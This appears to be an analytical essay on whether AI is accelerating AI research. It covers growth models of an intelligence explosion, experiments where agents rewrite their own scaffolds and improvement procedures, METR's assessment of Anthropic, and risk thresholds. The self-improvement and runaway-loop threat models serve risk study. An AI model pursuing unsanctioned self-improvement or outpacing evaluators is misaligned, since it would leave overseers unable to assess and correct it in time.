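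Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but that one metric was too little evidence for it. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, and the same formula gives an uplift of only 1.6. Another commenter argued that most of the new code probably goes into products, which may be good for business but doesn't advance research. A commenter who builds software with agents said the team could now test ideas much faster but found good ones about as often as before.

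Others doubted that researchers divide their time so sensibly. The estimate from Demirer and colleagues strengthens this doubt. If their elasticity of 0.25 applied to coding and other work at Anthropic, Kwa's formula would imply that coding had become about 270 times faster, which is hard to believe. Either the two kinds of work replace each other much more easily at Anthropic than the estimate suggests, or its staff write a lot of code that adds little to research.

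Anthropic's third-quarter figure of over 45 times the 2024 level makes the method harder to use. Putting 45 into the same formula gives an uplift of 6.7 in the Cobb-Douglas case, but the result ranges from 3.7 to 12 as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2, so the lucky cancellation no longer holds. It also seems more likely that the value of a line fell sharply than that researchers became more than twice as productive in one quarter.

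Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate the speed-up of research as a whole, because research also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research scales with labour to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times faster, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of a third, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only 1.4 times faster, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of eight.

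## Whether each gain makes the next one easier

Some gains speed up research only once. In a November 2026 video for investors, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown described how the company's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help (transcribed by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2026). Moving to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. The work saved labour and gave Anthropic more chips to choose from, but running on AMD chips does not make Claude better at research.

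Other gains help to produce the next one. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and the company takes ten months to double the amount of AI work it gets from its chips. After that, it can do research twice as fast. The next doubling will also take ten months if it requires twice as much research, 7.5 months if it requires 1.5 times as much, and 15 months if it requires three times as much. The gains feed back into research in all three cases, but progress speeds up only if the next doubling requires less than twice as much research.

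### A simple growth model

Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing. Economists often use a formula like this one for its growth rate:

(1/*S*) d*S*/d*t* = *k* *S*^(*a*λ − β)

The constant *k* sets the starting pace. λ is the return to research input, so doubling the input multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as *S* grows, so each doubling of *S* divides the pace by 2^β. The parameter *a* is the share of research input that grows with *S*, while the rest, such as human staff and experiment compute, stays fixed.

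Growth accelerates only if *a*λ is greater than β. For example, with β = 1 and λ = 1.4, each doubling of *S* takes about 0.76 times as long as the last if *a* = 1 (2^−0.4), and about 1.23 times as long if *a* = 0.5 (2^0.3).

| Doubling of *S* | Months needed if *a* = 1 | Months needed if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.1 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| 5th | 4.0 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 1.0 | 78 |
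| All ten | 46 | 363 |

The two companies look much the same for the first two years, but one takes four years to make its software about 1,000 times as efficient (ten doublings), and the other takes thirty.

Past growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, and the λ of 1.4 comes from setting β to 1 for convenience. That value may look too high, because it implies that doubling research input more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is still 1.4 and growth still accelerates if *a* = 1, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last instead of 0.76.

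Whitfill and Wu show that *a* depends on how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. If they are easy substitutes, AI labour eventually dominates and *a* is effectively 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, *a* is the exponent on labour, and Ho and Whitfill's guess of a third would require λ/β to exceed 3. If labour and compute are complements, more AI labour eventually stops helping, and growth can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an intelligence explosion.

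### Why the formula can't hold forever

With *a* = 1, infinitely many doublings take only about four years in total, so *S* becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. One reason it can't is that somebody has to build each improvement into a working system before it can speed up research, and the formula leaves out this delay. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of trips fit into any period, and *S* stays finite.

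Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each trip around the loop takes four months and adds *S*² to *S*. Starting from 1, *S* would be 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 after 16 months. A minimum time per trip rules out infinite growth but not an explosion in the ordinary sense, although a company would have to find much larger improvements on each trip. Ord argues that this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, is the default once a growth model includes the time each trip takes.

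Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which a company can run more and more copies of an AI researcher. In such a model, a thousand mediocre researchers are equal to some smaller number of brilliant ones. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its research to make the AI more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to research

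Ideas seem to get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Language model developers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting a poor balance between model size and the amount of data.

To estimate λ/β, researchers divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, does this for language models. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. Tadepalli also lists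 earlier estimates:

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (earlier estimate) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports the same pattern in an older set of estimates. The medians for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin.

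These numbers also probably make an explosion look more likely than it is. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers, but the companies' compute for experiments also grew and must have contributed to the gains. A ratio just above 1 is enough for an explosion only if *a* = 1. If *a* is a third, none of the central estimates in the table is high enough.

Tadepalli's second condition is that AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise those tasks limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. Taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more work. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the result depends on ranges chosen to span the published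 evidence.

The simulation is more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The plausible range for efficiency progress runs from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which amounts to assuming that *a* = 1. If *a* were 0.5, the efficiency ratio would have to exceed 2, and a rough calculation from Tadepalli's median and range suggests that fewer than one draw in ten would meet that threshold.

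### Programs that rewrite themselves

The growth model estimates feedback from industry totals. A few small experiments have tested for it directly, by letting a program rewrite itself and checking whether the new version is better at the job.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short scaffold that asked GPT-4 for several improved versions of a program and returned the one with the best score. They then gave the scaffold its own code to improve. They scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. The problem was to predict labels that follow a hidden rule, given examples in which some labels are wrong. GPT-4 could change any part of the scaffold, but GPT-4's weights and the scoring stayed fixed.

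The average score started at 61%, rose over the first one to three rounds and then levelled off. One of the improved scaffolds also beat the original on five new problems. It scored 75% on 3-SAT logic puzzles, compared with 21% for the original, but only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%, on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The scaffold had therefore become better at improving other programs, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that such a scaffold is not necessarily better at improving itself.

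With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure lowered the average score, and only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Some of GPT-3.5's edits did little harm to a short solution but damaged the scaffold's longer code, which was then used to make the next edit. A loop can compound mistakes as easily as improvements, so it is useful only if the model is good enough.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether self-improvement makes further improvement easier. In it, a coding agent edited its own tools and working methods. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next stayed the same. Another model suggested each change, using fixed instructions. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. Models passed that score long ago, but the paper's comparison runs are still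 informative.

In one of these, the original agent made every change, so better agents could not help make later improvements. The score still reached 39%, although the gains tapered off quickly. On this evidence, 19 of the 30 points came from ordinary search and 11 from having better agents do the editing. Editing was also more reliable when the improved agents did it, with 51% of the new agents still able to edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes.

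The extra 11 points may be partly due to higher spending, since the full version cost about $22,000 and the comparison about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The result also depends on the task being programming, because an agent that gets better at fixing code also gets better at editing its own, and improvement at an unrelated task such as writing poetry would not help in this way.

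Even among coding agents, the one that performs best doesn't always produce the best successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that was built to account for this and rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. A company that always builds on its highest-scoring agent could pass over one whose successors would have been better.

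In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed another fixed part by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its improvements. Agents that had practised reviewing papers and designing robot rewards added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. They were then good at producing agents for an unfamiliar task, which was grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, so the agents had learned something general about improving agents. This is clearer evidence of better self-improvement than a higher benchmark score, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that it does not establish self-accelerating improvement.

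### An ignition test

The most direct test in AI research comes from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system called AIDE² rewrite the code of a research agent. Each new version had a fixed budget for a set of machine-learning and programming tasks, and the system kept it only if its results on hidden data beat the previous best. The models stayed the same throughout. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, and Gemini 3 Flash ran the agents.

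In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The last improvement came at step 85, and two other full runs found only two and four improvements. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a task very different from those used for selection. The changes included dividing the agent's effort between trying new approaches and refining old ones, and having it work from short summaries instead of its full history.

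However, the human-built agent did all of the rewriting in this run. To see whether an improved agent should take over, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of further rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one.

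The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. That would be a large advantage if real, but Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because three runs per agent are too few. The results do suggest that the improved agent was at least not much worse in its new role. The final grades were all close to the main run's 0.778, which may mean that further scaffold changes would have helped little with these models.

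None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so their gains may have levelled off sooner than those from a developer's loop would. A developer could use the better scaffold to help train a better model, then improve the scaffold again around that model. Each cycle would take much longer and cost far more, which makes it very hard to run the loop enough times to be sure.

### Lambert's complexity brake

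Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, accepts that AI is already improving AI but expects the process, which he calls "lossy self-improvement", to weaken. He argues that a runaway loop has to keep going without people, produce larger gains each time and lose no efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent all three.

Lambert's main reason is that building a leading model is a problem of managing complexity. An agent can lower a single test loss, but the best researchers combine many ideas without damaging anything else. He says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also doubts that many similar agents would help much, because they tend to suggest the same ideas. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress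 becomes.

In the growth model, complexity raises β, duplicated work lowers λ, and dependence on people and scarce chips lowers *a*. Any of these effects could turn acceleration into slowdown. Lambert doesn't estimate how large they are, though, and a loop that loses some of each gain can still accelerate if what remains is large enough.

Some of Lambert's supporting evidence is also weak. Allen cites the number of patents per person, which peaked in the late nineteenth century, but patents are a poor measure of discovery. Lambert recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers had high hopes for tools that automatically searched for better network designs, but that these tools never changed his job. They searched only within a range of designs that people had defined, whereas current agents can read papers and rewrite the training program. Lambert's point about agents repeating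 one another has held up better, as the near-identical ideas in Prime Intellect's contest suggest.

Lambert expects the trend to look more linear than exponential, which is a much stronger prediction than diminishing returns. With β = 1 and other inputs fixed, *S* grows in a straight line only if *a*λ is zero, which would mean that better AI gives research no extra help. If he means a straight line on a logarithmic chart, he is predicting steady exponential growth, which would still change AI very quickly.

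### Whether compute multipliers stack

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view. In the investor video, Brown says the company's compute multipliers "stack" and that each new one has a positive effect on the earlier ones. Willison's transcript shows that Brown also expects Claude to discover multipliers "entirely by itself", so that their number grows faster and faster.

The fact that improvements multiply together is a good answer to the objection that each one is small, but it doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. If a company finds a 1.2x multiplier every two months, its effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate. Progress accelerates only if the multipliers arrive more often or get larger.

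The gains could also get smaller. Suppose the first multiplier is 1.5, the next 1.25 and the next 1.125, with the gain halving each time. Even if the multipliers all multiply together in full and the company never stops finding more, the total never exceeds about 2.4. This is a simple form of the growth model's β, and Brown's argument doesn't rule it out.

Multipliers may not combine perfectly either. Two methods that each save a third of the compute when tested alone may save much less together if they fix the same weakness. For example, Defazio's averaging method and the warmup-stable-decay schedule are rival ways to handle the learning rate, so a company can't just multiply their gains. A new method can also make an older one useless, as happened with Kimi K3 in Prime Intellect's contest. Brown's claim that new multipliers help earlier ones may well be true of some pairs, but a company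 has to test each pair to find out.

The stronger part of Anthropic's case is that some multipliers speed up the search for others. Forethought argues that cheaper training lets the same budget cover more experiments, and a more capable model may suggest better ones. Both effects raise *a* in the growth model. However, Brown was speaking to potential investors, and his claim that Claude will find multipliers by itself is a forecast.

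A company could test the forecast against its own records by listing the size of each multiplier, when it was found, and how much staff time and compute it took to find. Shorter gaps between multipliers would not be enough to show that each gain makes the next one easier, because with staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, a company should find improvements faster even without help from AI.

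## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies hold the records that would show whether improvements are coming faster, and why, but they rarely share them. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, and METR published it on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

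Under the terms described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier speed.

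### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one score, because any single benchmark is too easy for later models or too hard for earlier ones. The index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*s*(*C* − *D*))

Here *p* is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

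If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *s* is 0.1, a model at 140 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 82%, one at 170 would score 95%, and one at 185 would score 99%. Going from 95% to 99% represents as much progress as going from 50% to 82%. Scores near the top are hard to interpret, since a few questions with wrong answer keys could hide a large gain. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already get nearly everything right.

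METR fitted one line to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and a steeper one to the scores of those after it. The steeper line rises by about 29 points a year, according to a LessWrong commenter who redrew METR's chart (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). METR puts the acceleration at 1.9 times, so the earlier pace must have been about 15 points a year.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
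|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include in the fit. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so an analyst has to assume how far apart the hard tasks are. If they are further apart than the main analysis assumes, recent models have made more progress than that analysis shows. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone are not enough to rule out a very small acceleration.

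METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with other companies' models would be misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. The newer unreleased models continued on the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

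### What METR saw but could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material, which METR listed in a table, includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the research process, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

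METR's view of the causes depends heavily on this hidden evidence. It is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster than before. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would now be 1.2, so AI would be making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast.

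Anthropic staff disagreed on how much of the change was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far on the dispute over experiment compute, because METR saw how Anthropic used its chips. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR found that labour easily replaces compute or only that Anthropic had enough new chips on order. A year is also short, and a company working at twice its old pace would not yet see a ceiling at six times today's pace.

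The acceleration happened while people were still running the research. METR reports that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

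Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used its result to estimate how much AI is helping each researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts this uplift at perhaps a factor of ten. Each of the three steps in her estimate depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

She starts from the premise that training compute and compute multipliers both raise a model's capability. Suppose each used to contribute half of the company's progress, or 0.5 out of 1. If overall progress doubles to 2 while training compute still contributes 0.5, the multipliers have to contribute 1.5, so the company must be improving its methods three times as fast as before. That factor would be 2.5 if multipliers used to contribute two-thirds of progress, and 4 if they used to contribute a third.

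Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. METR's guess of 80% supports the lower end. With equal contributions, multipliers would contribute 0.7 without AI and 1.5 with it, a factor of 2.1. This step also assumes that a point on the index still represents the same proportional increase in effective compute. If a point now takes a smaller increase, Anthropic's methods have improved less than the scores suggest.

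The next step is from better methods to labour. Cotra assumes the Cobb-Douglas form with labour and experiment compute equally important. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so finding multipliers two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Relation between labour and experiment compute | Labour needed for 2× | Labour needed for 3× |
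|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes, equal weights | 3 | 5 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Complements, equal weights, ρ = −0.4 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 1/3 | 8 | 27 |
| Strict complements | impossible | impossible |

The last row bears on the earlier dispute. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, labour and experiment compute can't be strict complements, because if they were, extra labour alone would have achieved nothing. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its usual pace. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as much as the old trend predicts, the range would fall from 4–9 to 2.7–6.

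Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up its easy improvements faster, while its human staff grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. For this reason she raises her estimate to about ten, a figure she calls very uncertain.

The growth model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose software efficiency normally rises 2.5-fold a year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the progress that a given research effort produces. After six months at double speed, the company's software is about 1.58 times as efficient as it would have been at the old pace. Double speed takes four times the labour at the start, but maintaining it takes (2 × 1.58)², or about ten times, after six months and 25 times after a year. If each doubling of efficiency cuts progress by only about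 30%, maintaining double speed takes about 6.3 times the labour after six months and ten times after a year.

If each doubling again halves progress, six months at triple speed would raise the requirement to 56 times the labour. Nobody has reported an uplift close to that. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore much easier to defend if Anthropic is finding multipliers about twice as fast as before than if it is finding them three times as fast.

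Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift would give each researcher ten days of thinking, reading and typing in every day, which is more than a team of ten would provide, because ten people get in one another's way. That is a very strong claim about work that still includes meetings and waiting for training runs. Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5 came from the amount of code alone. With Cotra's assumptions and equal contributions from training compute and multipliers, an uplift of 2.5 would raise overall progress by only about 30%, the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic's models have improved since then, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

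### A randomised test of two models

A trial avoids most of these assumptions because researchers can measure how much more people get done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same task of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time.

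People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so keener or more skilled people could not choose the better one. Everyone also did the same task, which avoids a problem in studies of ordinary work, where people with better AI often take on different tasks.

The result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made a researcher twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make the same researcher 3.6 times as fast. For Fable 5 to make the researcher ten times as fast, Opus 4.6 would already have to make them 5.6 times as fast. Anthropic's staff also use stronger internal models than Fable 5, so their speedup could be higher.

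Making a program faster is a nearly ideal task for an agent, because the agent can time each version within minutes. The pilot counted only active human time, so it would not count time a researcher spent waiting for a long experiment. The pilot is good evidence that a new model can make a large difference to a researcher's work on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence about a whole research project.

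### What staff say about their own speed-up

Anthropic's staff gave a higher number than any of these calculations. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in October in which employees clicked an emoji to estimate the speed-up from Anthropic's strongest internal model. Their average answer was about 12 times. Cotra points out that this closely matches her figure of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the match may well be a coincidence.

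People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 19% slower. Current models are far better, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

Self-reports also vary with the question. In a survey published by METR (2026) in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects answers about speed to be higher. Someone who uses an agent to produce three extra charts has worked faster, but the charts may not have been worth making by hand. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they expected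 2.5-fold by March 2027. The upward trend is more believable than the levels, provided that respondents' bias stayed about the same.

Anthropic staff had earlier reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but this figure is hard to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, the figure means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour without it. The post's author thought this very unlikely. An employee who finishes one task in a quarter of the time could honestly answer "four" without meaning anything so strong.

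METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence.

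A randomised trial can easily understate the average uplift from AI if it loses the heaviest users, whereas a poll of enthusiastic staff overstates it. Trials need some people to work without AI, and the people who gain most from it are increasingly unwilling to do so. When METR tried to repeat its developer study, it was probably missing data on the most active users (METR, 2026). It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people another reason not to take part. METR's pilot design avoids part of this problem by giving everybody a model.

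### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI publishes more about how its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. The median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure roughly doubled in five weeks to about $7,500 a day by 15 August, according to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's chart, which is at least ten times the median.

The growth shows that OpenAI's researchers want far more AI labour than they used to, which is hard to explain if the agents are useless. But it measures input, which can grow without more useful output. A researcher could raise the bill by running four agents on the same problem and keeping one answer. Agents also cost money on the many tasks they fail to finish.

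It can't keep doubling every five weeks for long either. At $7,500 a day, each researcher would cost about $1.9 million over 250 working days. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of the public price, as dprkay supposes, four more doublings would raise it to about $3 million a year per researcher. Cheaper models would delay reaching that level, though perhaps only by months.

OpenAI has not released an estimate of overall acceleration like METR's. OpenAI's data are consistent with AI speeding up research substantially, but also with its agents doing a lot of work of modest value.

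### Other explanations for the change

The most serious challenge to METR's view of the causes is a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models. On the ordinary Epoch index, the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of that speed-up. The pace of Anthropic's models did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Epoch AI likewise linked an earlier acceleration, visible on three of the four measures it examined, to reasoning models.

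On this view, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because the agents of the time were too weak. If one company could double its pace without much help from AI, a doubling at another company is not by itself evidence of such help.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going. But METR's reasons for the claim about AI assistance are mostly redacted. One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment favours an explanation that does not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

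If reasoning training gave a one-off benefit, the line would stay straight in 2027, or flatten once Anthropic can no longer devote a larger share of its compute to that training. The line could get steeper if help from AI keeps growing. A straight line would fit both accounts, because growing help from AI could be just enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find.

dprkay tried several other ways of drawing the trend. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, so its arrival could have produced a jump as well as a change in pace. With a jump included, the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster pace begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model. The distinction matters because a company can't get the benefit of moving to a larger class of model every year. If eight of the last year's 29 points came from such a jump, the remaining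 21 would be only 1.4 times the old pace.

dprkay nonetheless suspects that METR is right about the current rate, and that it was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The same comment guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 50% to 100% a year, and warns that the data may be too noisy to distinguish one line from another. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also exaggerate the later acceleration.

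Most of the evidence behind the index comes from tasks with clear answers, and earlier sections showed that models are much weaker at choosing a question or judging an ambiguous result. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but more slowly at research taste, which a fully automated loop would also need.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting acceleration, since investors may well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published its figures on Claude's coding days after filing to go public, and that nobody had audited them.

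But Anthropic has not always chosen the more impressive number. In its public risk report of August 2026, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). In the private version, which Brinsa describes, the central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had a reason for caution, because its own safety rules treat a doubling as a warning sign.

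METR has weaknesses too, and disclosed several. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Even so, it is the only outside group to have published an assessment based on this kind of access, and it had no financial stake in the result.

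### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's plan for handling the risks of more capable models. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

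In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR estimated a doubling, ruled out faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. These findings appear to satisfy both conditions.

Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on details of the definition. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.7-fold increase by the policy's. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for all of the doubling or just most of it. But the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could cross the threshold before the benchmarks show a doubling.

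In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why speed matters for catastrophic risk

A faster pace is dangerous mainly because many precautions take a fixed amount of time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If the company was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 22 weeks. The same applies to testing a model for dangerous abilities, fixing a security hole or passing a law. Brinsa adds that a company may already be using a model to help build its successor while outsiders are still assessing the previous generation.

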